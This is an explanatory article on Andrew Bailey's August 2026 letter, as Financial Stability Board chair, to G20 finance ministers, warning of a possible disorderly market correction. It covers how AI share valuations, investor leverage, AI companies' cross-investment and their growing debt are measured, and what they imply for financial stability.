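# The Financial Stability Board chair's August 2026 warning on AI valuations, debt and a disorderly market correction

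## What the letter says, who wrote it and to whom

On 28 August 2026 Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote a two-page letter to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a forum of the world's major economies. The FSB published it on 31 August, the first day of their two-day meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. Bailey warned of a "potentially disorderly correction" in financial markets, in which falling prices lead to more selling and the fall could spread from one country to another. He linked this risk to the high prices of investments in artificial intelligence (AI), the growing use of borrowed money to buy shares, and the stakes that AI companies and their suppliers hold in one another. Much of the letter, though, is about the ability of the most capable AI models to attack the computer systems banks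 depend on.

Bailey was writing for people who use financial terms every day. A *valuation* is the price of a share, or of a whole company, relative to what the company earns or what investors expect it to earn. If a company earns $1 a year per share and the share costs $20, investors are paying 20 times earnings. If the price rises to $40 and earnings don't change, the valuation has doubled, and anyone who buys at $40 is paying for growth that hasn't happened yet. If investors then lose faith in that growth and go back to paying 20 times earnings, the share will lose half its price even though the company still earns the same amount.

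*Leverage* is the use of borrowed money, or of contracts with the same effect, to hold more assets than one's own money would buy. In *Leverage in the financial sector*, the Federal Reserve measures it for securities dealers by dividing their financial assets by their equity, roughly the part that belongs to the owners rather than to lenders. An investor who puts up $100, borrows another $100 and buys $200 of shares has a leverage of two. If the shares fall by 10 per cent, the investor loses $20, a fifth of the original $100, and still owes the lender the full $100.

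In financial markets, a correction is a fall in prices after a long rise. It is *disorderly* when forced sales and a lack of buyers push prices down further than the news alone would. For example, bad news about a company might justify a fall in its share price from $100 to $90. Some holders bought with borrowed money, and at $90 their lenders demand cash, so they have to sell at whatever price they can get. Other investors see the rush to sell and wait to buy. The share ends the day at $75, which is $15 lower than the news justified.

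### The Financial Stability Board and the G20

The FSB dates from the 2008 global financial crisis. In the FSB letter of July 2025, his first as chair, Bailey reminded the G20 that the FSB's purpose was to secure cooperation between countries on financial regulation. It brings together the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international financial institutions, groupings of regulators and committees of central bank experts, according to the FSB's press release on the August letter (2026). The FSB also consults about 70 further jurisdictions through regional groups. The Bank for International Settlements hosts its secretariat in Basel.

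The FSB cannot make binding rules. It recommends policies, and its members decide whether to turn them into law or supervision at home. The people who receive a warning from its chair therefore have the power to act on it but are free to ignore it. The FSB also checks what its members have done, and in its letter of October 2025 Bailey named monitoring, peer reviews and public disclosure as its tools for this. He acknowledged that after some fifteen years the agreed reforms had not been fully and consistently implemented. Implementation of Basel III, the international standard for how much capital banks must hold, was still incomplete. He also worried that the impetus for reform might be weakening.

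Bailey became chair of the FSB on 1 July 2025, according to an FSB notice (July 2025), and has been Governor of the Bank of England since March 2020. Many headlines called the August letter a warning from the Bank of England, but he wrote it as chair of the FSB. He wrote in the first person ("I remain concerned"), so the letter reads more as his own judgement than as a text the members negotiated line by line. Much of it nevertheless follows what the members had said jointly in June.

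His readers belong to the G20, which the Bretton Woods Project (2025), a group that monitors the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, describes as an informal forum. Its presidency rotates among members each year, and the United States took over on 1 December 2025. The Asheville meeting was the second of finance ministers and central bank governors under the American presidency.

### The argument about markets

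Bailey began with the Middle East. The financial system had so far absorbed the supply shock from the conflict there, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026). But dearer energy was keeping inflation up, borrowing had become more expensive, and the prices of several kinds of asset had begun to swing again, according to the summary on the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026). Higher interest rates matter here for two reasons. They press on everyone who has to borrow or to renew a loan, and they reduce what distant profits are worth today: a dollar due in ten years is worth about 74 cents now if interest is 3 per cent, and about 61 cents if it is 5 per cent. Companies whose profits lie mostly in the future, as those of many AI companies do, are the most exposed to that arithmetic. Bond markets were already under strain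 when Bailey wrote. Seers, reporting for Reuters, recalled that the US Treasury had stepped in earlier in August to cap the yields on long-term government bonds, which had reached their highest level in decades. (The yield is the return that a bond offers at its current price, and it rises as the price falls.)

Bailey wrote that "markets remain vulnerable to a potentially disorderly correction that could spread across borders". A Sky News report, which Manx Radio carried as *Artificial intelligence could cause global economic downturn*, quotes this warning, and the FSB's press release uses almost the same words. Bailey then described the weaknesses he saw.

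Government bonds are the first risk the letter lists. Governments are selling a great many of them, and with shorter maturities, so they must replace maturing debt more often. Some of the buyers are using borrowed money. The financial blogger Richter adds his own figure in *AI, Leverage out the Wazoo, Sky-High Asset Prices, Private Credit*: the United States alone takes on another $1 trillion of debt every three to five months.

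The next weakness was private credit, meaning loans that do not trade on public markets and are made to companies by investment funds and other nonbanks (financial firms other than banks, such as hedge funds, insurers and pension funds). Bailey warned that private credit has close ties to banks, so its losses may become theirs, and that outsiders cannot easily tell what the loans are worth. He also pointed to a liquidity mismatch, which arises when a fund lets investors withdraw their money sooner than it can sell its loans or collect on them.

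Last in this list came the prices of assets in general, which Bailey considered "stretched", above all for investments related to AI.

He then turned to leverage in the stock market, among both retail investors and professionals. Retail investors have been buying leveraged exchange-traded funds, which are listed funds that promise a multiple of the daily return of a share or an index. A fund with a multiple of two should gain 2 per cent on a day when the index rises by 1 per cent, and lose 2 per cent when it falls by 1 per cent. Retail investors have also taken up momentum strategies, buying whatever has recently gone up and selling whatever has recently gone down. People who follow such strategies tend to buy and sell at the same time. Among professionals, Bailey pointed to hedge funds that hold shares with borrowed money and also invest in government bonds, since trouble in one market could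 then reach the other. The Korean newspaper Financial News gives the same account in *AI and leverage pose global market correction risks* (2026).

Richter and the InvestmentNews article *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026) both quote a passage in which Bailey wrote, "Rising leverage is a feature of a maturing financial cycle". A financial cycle is the long swing in which credit and asset prices rise together and later fall together, and calling it maturing suggests that much of the rise is over. Bailey wrote that borrowing can "reinforce rising markets" and also "intensify declines", and he thought recent weeks had demonstrated this.

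Bailey's next point is less standard for a regulator. He wrote that investors' increased borrowing is interacting with high valuations and market concentration, and in particular with the growing cross-investment between AI companies and hyperscalers, "in a way that could amplify a future market correction". The problem, he wrote, is "not simply that investors are borrowing more", words that Roland (2026) also quotes in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*. Hyperscalers are the few companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, that run very large cloud data centres. Cross-investment means that AI companies and their suppliers own stakes in one another and also buy from one another.

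High valuations are more dangerous when investors have borrowed heavily and hold shares in only a few companies. An investor without debt can lose a lot on highly valued shares but can hold them for years. Borrowing to buy many unrelated shares is dangerous, but a bad year for one company leaves most of the collateral intact. Concentration removes that protection. Sky News reports that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, accounts for more than 7 per cent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so a fund tracking the index puts over seven cents of each dollar into Nvidia. Companies' investments in one another add a little to the risk. Nvidia invested in OpenAI in March 2026, and OpenAI's products run on Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI ran short of money, Nvidia could lose orders and see its stake lose value in the same month. Shares that look like separate holdings would fall together,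 including in the accounts of people who had borrowed to buy them.

Bailey's sentence treats cross-investment as a kind of market concentration, which is slightly loose. Either can exist without the other, though in the AI industry a few companies dominate an index and companies also own stakes in one another. The FSB's press release is looser still, replacing cross-investment with "AI-related optimism", which means something different. Optimism is a mood that may pass without anyone defaulting, while a stake in a customer is a balance-sheet entry that a regulator can ask to see. A&O Shearman's summary keeps Bailey's term.

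The passage on markets ends with Bailey's general fear that "a large shock or combination of shocks could concurrently trigger multiple vulnerabilities". Regulators call an event such as a jump in oil prices a shock, and use "vulnerability" for an existing weakness, such as a fund that promises investors quick withdrawals but holds loans it can't sell quickly. A vulnerability may last for years without causing harm. If one shock triggered several, it could strain government bonds, private credit and AI shares in the same week, when the investors who would normally buy in one market are busy covering losses in another.

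Bailey then turned to frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, and called cyber risk "the most immediate concern" for the financial system. Most of the rest of the letter deals with AI-driven attacks, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Bank of England governor warns of AI-related financial system risks* (2026), and the FSB led its own announcement with them. A cyberattack that spread through a technology provider shared by many banks could also set off a market correction, because it could, in Bailey's words, "undermine market confidence system-wide".

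### Forecasts that Bailey did not make

Several news reports went further than the text they quoted. The Sky News report opens with a warning from Bailey that AI could cause a worldwide economic downturn, but none of the four excerpts it quotes from the letter mentions a downturn. Bernama's *Bank Of England Governor*, which takes its story from the agencies PA Media and dpa, likewise describes AI unleashing a "global economic downturn" that starts with the bursting of an AI bubble. Yoon (2026), in *BoE Governor Bailey Warns G20*, cites a BBC report that a slowdown in the growth of AI could lead to the correction. City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns markets are not ready for the rise (or fall) of AI* describes a chain reaction in which share prices fall back, investors lose trillions of dollars, and the losses force them to act on their holdings of bonds and other assets, with further effects following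 from that.

That sequence is City AM's, though it is plausible and Bailey may well believe something like it. The passages that newspapers, lawyers and bloggers have quoted from the letter support a narrower claim, that valuations, leverage and cross-investment would make a correction worse once it had begun. Bailey does not identify a trigger in those passages. Disappointing AI profits are an obvious candidate, but so are a rise in interest rates, new developments in the Middle East and a large cyberattack. The quoted passages also do not mention a bubble, and they mention economic growth only where Bailey argues that the safe release of AI models would support both growth and financial stability (quoted in Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*).

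The FSB's own summary of the letter (2026) and the published extracts also give no probability or date for the correction, no size for the fall in prices and no estimate of lost output. This makes the warning hard to refute. Bailey wrote only of what could happen, so he will not have been wrong even if markets rise for another two years. The omission is defensible. Official bodies avoid predicting crashes, partly because a prediction might help to cause one. Bailey also gave his own reason in the FSB's April 2026 letter. He distinguished uncertainty, which makes it difficult to attach a probability to an expected outcome, from unpredictability, where one may not be able to foresee the outcome at all, and wrote that the war had increased both. On that view, a percentage would be of little use. The August letter is best read as a list of weak points and how they connect, and the evidence for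 it has to come from elsewhere.

### What was new in August

Bailey had written to the G20 before about a sudden fall in markets. The table compares the August letter with three earlier ones and with the statement that followed the June 2026 meeting of the FSB Plenary, which brings the FSB's members together.

| Subject | October 2025 letter | November 2025 letter | April 2026 letter | June 2026 Plenary | August 2026 letter |
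|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High asset valuations | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI-related valuations in particular | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leverage in government bond markets | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private credit | In passing, as "private finance" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several weaknesses giving way at once | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leverage in shares | No | No | No | No | Yes |
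| Cross-investment among AI companies | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Frontier AI and cyber risk | Only the risks of AI as a tool in finance | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The oldest part of the warning is the risk of a disorderly market fall. In October 2025 Bailey wrote that markets had rebounded to valuations which "could now be at odds with" the economic and geopolitical outlook, leaving them "susceptible to a disorderly adjustment". In a separate section of that letter, he discussed AI as a technology that banks and insurers were adopting, without connecting it to asset prices. The dangers he described were those of any new technology in a regulated industry, such as dependence on a few suppliers and poor control over the models.

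The FSB letter of November 2025 went to the G20 heads of state and government and had a milder tone. Bailey devoted much of it to economic growth. He wrote that nonbanks using leveraged trading strategies had taken on a larger role in government bond markets, often across borders, and put private credit at about $2 trillion. The letter does not mention AI or stretched valuations.

By April 2026 the war had made Bailey more worried. He feared that several weaknesses might give way at once, in "a double or triple 'whammy'". He thought a shift in investors' concerns from inflation to growth was especially worth watching. The war had so far mainly moved interest rates, because investors were thinking about inflation. If they began to worry about growth instead, share prices could fall abruptly when people were already doubting the value of private assets. He also singled out AI companies, which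 need very large investments but have uncertain returns, and said a war that made money tighter could worsen this existing weakness. His April letter had therefore already raised the stretched AI valuations that supplied many of the headlines in August.

The FSB's statement on its June 2026 Plenary, held in London on 1 June, was another source for the August letter. Members were concerned that "a combination of shocks could concurrently trigger multiple vulnerabilities", which Bailey repeated nearly word for word in August. They also listed two new developments that complicated the outlook: the war and powerful frontier models, which might sharply increase cyber risk. The August letter was therefore Bailey's first to mention frontier AI, but the FSB had already discussed it. Central Banking's article *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* calls the focus on AI a departure from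 his previous two letters. This is true of the emphasis, but the article omits what he had written about AI companies in April.

The new points about markets are therefore leverage in shares and AI companies' investments in one another. Seers also treats the leverage as the emerging concern and the rest of the market passage as repetition, and Wealth Professional, in *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*, calls it the "newer concern". In the earlier letters and the June statement, wherever Bailey or the members specified a market, the borrowing they described was in government bonds. The August letter adds borrowing in the stock market, some of it by the general public. This was new to the FSB's correspondence, but the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of July 2026 had already recorded a significant rise in hedge funds' leverage in equity markets.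 It also said that the weaknesses it was tracking were more likely to materialise together than they had been in December. Bailey presented that report to the press as governor, and seven weeks later he raised the concern with the G20 and added the point about AI companies investing in one another.

The ministers and governors replied in general terms. In the US Treasury's *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026), issued after the Asheville meeting, they supported the FSB's work and pledged to address "potential financial sector vulnerabilities". They welcomed investment in AI for its potential productivity benefits and acknowledged that it carried risks, including some to the financial sector. They did not mention AI valuations, leverage in shares or cross-investment. China objected to four paragraphs of the statement, but those dealt with the world economy and energy trade, imbalances between countries,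 and government debt, so a Chinese veto does not explain the omission.

Bailey wrote to them again in October, before a meeting in Bangkok that the FSB (2026) lists for that month. The FSB's announcement, which Basar (2026) reproduces in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, names volatile government bond markets, private credit and AI as the risks he stressed. It doesn't mention share prices or investors' borrowing to buy shares.

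## How stretched AI valuations are measured, and whether they are too high

In his letter, Bailey called asset prices "stretched", especially for AI-related investments. The same share can look expensive or reasonably priced depending on whether its price is compared with last year's profit, the average profit of the past ten years or the profit forecast for next year.

### The main yardsticks

Investors often measure valuations with the forward price-to-earnings ratio (forward P/E), a share's price divided by analysts' projected earnings per share for the next 12 months, according to Ammon News' *‘Buckle up’*. A share that costs $100 and should earn $4 next year has a forward P/E of 25. The ratio's weakness is that it relies on forecasts. Analysts tend to be optimistic late in a boom, so the ratio can look moderate just before profits fall. If the company earns only $2 a share, its buyers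 will have paid 50 times earnings.

The cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE) does not require a forecast. Analysts divide the price by average inflation-adjusted annual earnings over the past ten years, so a single good or bad year makes little difference. But the ratio makes companies that have grown quickly look more expensive than their current earnings suggest. If a company's earnings averaged $2.50 a share over the decade and are now $5, a price of $100 is 20 times current earnings but gives a CAPE of 40. Most of Nvidia's profits are recent, so a high CAPE for Nvidia mainly reflects its growth.

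Neither ratio takes interest rates into account, although investors can buy government bonds instead of shares. The *equity risk premium* is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds, as compensation for the risk of loss. Analysts can't observe expectations directly, so they use a substitute, which at the Bank of England is the excess CAPE yield. A CAPE of 40 means $2.50 of average earnings for every $100 of shares, a yield of 2.5 per cent. If government bonds yield 2 per cent after inflation, the excess is 0.5 percentage points. The lower this figure, the less extra return investors get for holding shares. The figure alone doesn't show whether it is low because shares have become more expensive or because bond yields have risen while share prices stayed the same. Like CAPE, it also leaves out growth.

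Market concentration is the share of an index's value that its largest companies make up. It doesn't measure how expensive shares are, so a concentrated market can be cheap, but it affects how far the index falls when those companies lose value. If AI companies make up a quarter of an index and lose 40 per cent of their value while all other shares hold steady, the index falls by 10 per cent. If they make up half, it falls by 20 per cent.

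### Why small changes in expectations move prices so much

A short formula connects price, growth and interest rates. If a company will pay its shareholders D next year, if that payout then grows at a rate g every year, and if investors demand a yearly return of r, then

price = D / (r − g)

Economists call this the Gordon growth model. It is the sum of what every future payout is worth today. Next year's payout is worth D/(1 + r), the one after it D(1 + g)/(1 + r)², and so on for ever. As long as r is larger than g, each term is smaller than the one before, and the sum comes to D/(r − g).

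| Case | r | g | r − g | Price | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8% | 5% | 3% | 33 times D | |
| Investors expect slower growth | 8% | 4% | 4% | 25 times D | −25% |
| They also demand a higher return | 9% | 4% | 5% | 20 times D | −40% |

Next year's payout is the same in all three rows. In the second, investors expect slightly less growth, and the price is a quarter lower. With the payout fixed, the price depends only on the gap between r and g, so a one-point rise in r alone would have lowered it by the same amount. A fall of 40 per cent is also within the range that officials prepare for. In July 2026 Bank of England staff modelled a 45 per cent fall in American shares over six quarters, starting from a reassessment of AI's productivity and profits.

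Shares in a slow-growing company lose less of their value when expected growth falls by a given amount, because their price assumed less growth to begin with. If r is 8 per cent and g is 2 per cent, the shares are worth about 17 times D. If g then falls to 1 per cent, they are worth about 14 times D, a fall of 14 per cent instead of 25.

The return r is the yield on safe bonds plus the equity risk premium, so rising bond yields can bring AI shares down even if the AI business does well. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) warn of this in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, an article for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The yield on ten-year American government bonds had already passed 5 per cent in September, according to 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of the IMF's findings. In November the Bank of England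 found yields near two-decade highs in several advanced economies.

The Bank added that AI investment increases the demand for capital and may be pushing up real interest rates around the world. If so, the boom raises r as well as expected growth. Conversely, if companies cut back on data centres, interest rates might ease and limit the fall in share prices, though expensive energy and heavy government borrowing could still keep yields high.

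The formula is crude because it assumes constant growth, which no company has. The sum also has no finite value for a company that grows faster than r for ever. When a company is growing very fast, analysts forecast the early years one by one and apply the formula only to the slower years that follow. Some AI companies pay out little or nothing, so D has to stand for what they could pay one day. These adjustments make the valuation of such companies depend even more on distant years.

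### The readings for 2026

In December 2025 the Bank of England judged American share valuations close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble, the boom in internet shares that ended in 2000. It said British valuations were close to their most stretched since the 2008 financial crisis.

The Bank of England reported in July that by late June 2026 the S&P 500 had gained around 10 per cent since that judgement, and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, had gained 97 per cent since the start of the year. Much of the good news about earnings was real, but on some measures prices had risen faster than earnings. The excess CAPE yield of the S&P 500 had edged down towards levels last seen in the dot-com bubble.

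CAPE uses past earnings, so it may overstate how expensive shares are. The Bank therefore also calculated an excess yield for American shares from the earnings that analysts expected three years ahead. This yield was also around historical lows, even though analysts had raised their forecasts after good results in early 2026, so the shares did not look cheap even after allowing for expected growth.

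The Bank then left out the 30 S&P 500 shares most affected by AI. The remaining shares' excess CAPE yield was still around its lowest since 2007, so American shares were generally expensive and AI optimism cannot be the only cause. Higher bond yields may be part of the explanation, since they lower every company's excess yield.

The Bank estimated that AI companies made up about half of the S&P 500's value in June 2026, up from about a quarter at the end of 2022. The index accounts for around half the value of the world's listed shares, so its AI companies account for roughly a quarter. AI companies also make up a high share of indices in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but a much lower share of British indices. The Bank expected OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public, which could further raise AI companies' share of American indices.

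The "about half" figure depends on a broad definition. The Bank took its list of AI companies from the holdings of funds that specialise in AI and counted each company's whole value. Alphabet, Google's parent, still earns most of its money from advertising, and that business would survive if AI proved disappointing. Narrower definitions give lower figures. In October 2025 the seven largest technology companies, known as the Magnificent Seven, made up 33 per cent of the index (Moneim, 2025, *IMF warns of elevated financial stability risks amid asset overvaluation, rising debt*). The information technology sector, which leaves out Alphabet and Amazon, made up about 35 per cent. Even on that definition, the IMF considered the market more concentrated than in the dot-com period (The Irish Times, 2025, *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns*).

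The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2026 named excessive valuations of AI-related assets among the most prominent market risks, according to 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026). The IMF also acknowledged that profits at the companies at the core of the AI industry had so far relieved some of the pressure on valuations, according to another 金融界 article. It warned that prices could fall if AI investment and profits weakened or proved less lasting than investors expected.

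In November, the Bank of England reported repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn, and share prices had fallen sharply. Valuations still looked high and depended heavily on whether AI would deliver the expected profits, according to 中财网's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the Bank's report. The European Central Bank took a similar view that month. In its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote that valuations depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI-related firms.

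### The case that prices are justified

Profits are the best argument for high AI valuations. Many dot-com companies had none, whereas Vamvakidis and Wu describe the recent earnings growth of the companies driving the AI boom as "exceptional". The IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) attributes the share rally before the war partly to a surge in profitability in many sectors, not only technology. A year earlier, according to Moneim, analysts were cutting their profit-margin forecasts for most sectors but had left those for the Magnificent Seven largely intact.

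In the autumn of 2025, Van Leenders, a strategist quoted by Ammon News, said that the valuations of the big American technology companies were "not excessive" based on forward price-to-earnings ratios. He still thought the market was in about the third of five stages of a bubble, because of the speed of AI investment and the way companies were financing one another.

Revenue has also grown very fast. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026). Few forecasters expected such growth. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach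 a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

People who called AI overhyped in 2024 or 2025 because they thought nobody would pay for it were therefore wrong. But share prices depend on what investors expect, so a company can exceed every superforecaster's forecast and still fall short of what its shareholders expected when they bought. Valuations rose along with revenue, so shareholders have been paying for higher expected results each year.

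### The case that prices are too high

Some of the profits are less reassuring than they look, because one AI company's revenue is often another's spending. Suppose a hyperscaler buys $100 billion of chips. The chipmaker records $100 billion of revenue this year, while the hyperscaler spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chips. If it expects to use them for five years, it deducts only $20 billion from this year's profit. The two companies' combined reported profits are higher for now, even if customers haven't yet paid anything to use the chips. If the chips become outdated after three years, the hyperscaler should have deducted about $33 billion a year and has been overstating its profit. How long AI chips stay useful is uncertain. The Bank of England found that shortages were keeping older chips in demand, but that rapid innovation could shorten their lives.

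Cash flow is harder to inflate, since the whole $100 billion leaves the hyperscaler's account when it pays, and its trend is worse. Colliander (2026), in *IMF*, reported from the IMF's October findings that hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, is falling quickly. This is normal for a company that is building something valuable, but it means that the investment has yet to produce its return.

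Chipmakers' profits also depend on very few customers. According to the Bank, spending by five hyperscalers provides revenue for data-centre companies and makers of chips and other hardware, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic need the hyperscalers' finished data centres to earn anything. If the five cut their budgets, analysts would have to lower earnings forecasts for many companies at once. Companies also hold stakes in one another, and Vujčić wrote that such circular financing makes it hard to gauge "intrinsic demand", meaning what customers would buy without money from their suppliers.

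The long-term forecasts depend on several conditions. Builders have to find enough electricity, chips and water for the data centres, and much of the chip supply chain is in East Asia. AI also has to be reliable and affordable enough for businesses to adopt. The Bank pointed out that long, complex tasks use far more computing, which could make some uses of AI agents too expensive to spread widely. Even where the technology works, businesses may take years to trust it, so revenue can lag well behind capability. Colliander reported that in October the IMF saw growing signs that the economic gains from AI could be smaller than expected.

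Competition could then take away much of any profit. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could be cheaper to operate than the proprietary models of OpenAI or Anthropic, according to the Bank's November report, quoted in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank was writing about cyber risk, but a cheaper substitute also limits what the leading companies can charge.

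OpenAI's latest figures are more concrete evidence that AI valuations may be too high. Fortune, relying on The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. If revenue had been growing fast enough to triple in a year, or nearly 10 per cent a month, it would have risen by about $10 billion over those two months. OpenAI insists that it is "rapidly growing". Two months is a short time, and a pause can have harmless causes. But OpenAI also made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue for the quarter, so it needs growth to resume soon.

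The revenue figures are hard to compare because companies count sales through partners differently. Many outlets had put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion in September. According to Axios, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), that figure included the full value of sales through partners, which is how Anthropic counts its own revenue. Any total for the two companies therefore depends on the method used, and an investor has to adjust for the difference before comparing their price-to-revenue ratios.

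Valuation models support the view that prices are too high. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (2025) found that the prices of risky assets were well above what the models implied. But such models rely on past relationships between prices, profits and interest rates, so they would signal overvaluation both in a bubble and at the start of a lasting rise in productivity.

The figures available in late 2026 can't prove either side right. It is reasonable to say that AI shares are expensive on most measures and that the profits so far are real. Calling the shares a bubble also requires a judgement about profits in the 2030s, for which there is little evidence. Bailey's warning requires only that prices leave little room for profits to fall short of expectations, which the measures do support.

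### How AI could succeed while its shares fall

AI shares can be overpriced even if the technology succeeds. The internet changed commerce as thoroughly as its enthusiasts had hoped, but by then many of the people who bought internet shares in 1999 had lost most of their money. Some people misread a warning about AI shares as a prediction that the technology will fail, and answer it with the latest evidence of what AI can do.

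In the formula, D is a particular company's payout to its shareholders. Customers may keep most of a technology's benefits as lower prices, and rivals may win the rest. Bailey made this point when he said that "Everybody is currently priced to be a winner" (City AM, *Andrew Bailey warns on AI*). Suppose five companies are competing for a market that will be worth $1 trillion to whoever wins it. If investors value each company at $400 billion, they have paid $2 trillion in total. Even if AI delivers the full $1 trillion, the investors as a group will lose half their money. Bailey returned to the theme on 1 October (Dina, 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*).

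AI valuations also depend on when profits arrive. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that, in a lecture in Zurich on 9 November, Bailey named three ways AI investment could threaten financial stability: markets may overvalue the returns, profits may arrive late, and public trust may weaken. Delay alone lowers the present value of profits. At a required return of 8 per cent, $100 of profit due in five years is worth $68 today. If the same $100 arrives three years later, it is worth $54 today, about a fifth less. Bailey also credited AI investment with supporting British economic activity, particularly in business services, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026), which is consistent with his warning in the same lecture.

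Technical progress may even lower some share prices. According to Colliander, the IMF also sees growing signs that AI may need less investment than expected. If engineers find a way to run the same model on half the chips, its users benefit, but chipmakers could sell fewer chips. Cheaper AI might still attract so many new users that total demand for chips rises, which is what chipmakers' shareholders are betting on.

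### Warnings that came too early

Officials have been uneasy about these valuations for some time. In October 2025 the IMF called the valuations of risky assets stretched and noted that prices can fall abruptly after technology booms. *IMF flags tech boom, repricing threats rising* (Grace-Curran, 2025) reported that the IMF also drew parallels with the dot-com years. In the spring of 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, went further and told the BBC: "We expect there will be an adjustment at some point." She declined to say when or by how much, according to *Stock markets are too high and set to fall* (Jack).

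Investors who sold on these warnings missed large gains. A semiconductor index rose by 97 per cent between the start of 2026 and June, and it would have to fall by 49 per cent, close to a crash, to return to the level at which an investor sold at the start of the year. Smaller gains are more easily reversed, since a 9 per cent fall, which is fairly common, erases a 10 per cent rise. During the dot-com boom, Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, asked in December 1996 how one could recognise "irrational exuberance" in asset prices, and American shares went on rising until March 2000.

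This record is a good reason not to use valuation ratios to decide when to sell. An expensive share need not become cheaper by a given date, and earnings may grow until the price looks reasonable. A fall in prices wouldn't prove the officials right either, because someone who warns every six months will eventually do so just before a fall. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a single week of November 2026, but prices soon recovered part of the loss.

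But regulators have a different task from investors. They need to know how far prices could fall and who would be unable to bear the loss, and they don't need to predict when the fall will happen to answer either question. For them, a further rise in prices makes the warning more pressing if prices have risen faster than earnings, as they had by June on some of the Bank's measures.

On 10 November, Breeden said that the sell-off in AI shares seemed orderly and that a repricing of AI companies' shares and debt was not necessarily worrying, according to 新浪网's *英国央行副行长：近期AI股抛售有序 暂不构成紧迫风险* (2026). This fits the Bank's view in July that a fall in share prices alone would be unlikely to threaten British financial stability directly.

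## How AI companies borrow and invest in one another

When a company's shares fall, its shareholders lose money, but the company doesn't owe any more than before. But a company that has borrowed to build a data centre owes the same interest whether the building is full or half empty, and if it can't pay, its lenders lose money too.

The FSB's members discussed this danger in Basel on 16 and 17 November 2026, at their first Plenary since Bailey's August letter. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported in *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念* that they noted rapid growth in the debt companies were issuing to pay for AI investment. If AI valuations or revenue fell short of expectations, borrowers could struggle to repay and some might default. The members still considered the financial system resilient. Their concern had shifted to AI companies' debt since their meeting in Riyadh a year earlier, when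 they had worried about a sudden fall in the prices of AI-related securities. In August, Bailey had described leverage among investors, although SiliconANGLE understood him to also mean the debt in circular deals between AI companies and hyperscalers.

### From the decision to build to the final lender

A hyperscaler that builds a data centre has to pay for land, a building, a power supply and a very large number of chips. The simplest source of money is the cash it earns from advertising, software or cloud services. If it uses that cash and the data centre earns too little, its shareholders bear the loss and nobody defaults. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November *Financial Stability Report*, strong cash flow had reduced the hyperscalers' need to borrow, at least until 2026.

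In 2026 the hyperscalers borrowed much more, mostly by selling bonds to investors such as insurers and pension funds. The Bank of England estimated that their AI-related bond issuance would more than double that year to over $305 billion, Morningstar reported. This is around 8 per cent of all investment-grade corporate bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Together with chipmakers and data-centre operators, the hyperscalers would borrow more than the British government. A hyperscaler owes interest on its bonds whatever a particular data centre earns, so its shareholders again lose first. Bondholders go unpaid only if the whole company gets into trouble, but they can lose money sooner if they have to sell when the bonds' price is low.

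The Federal Reserve's figures are higher because it counted more kinds of AI-related debt. It reports that borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of this debt by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. AI-related debt made up about 31 per cent of investment-grade bond issuance in 2026, up from less than 6 per cent in 2023. That share is far above the Bank's 8 per cent partly because the Federal Reserve compared AI borrowing only with the bonds of nonfinancial companies, a much smaller total.

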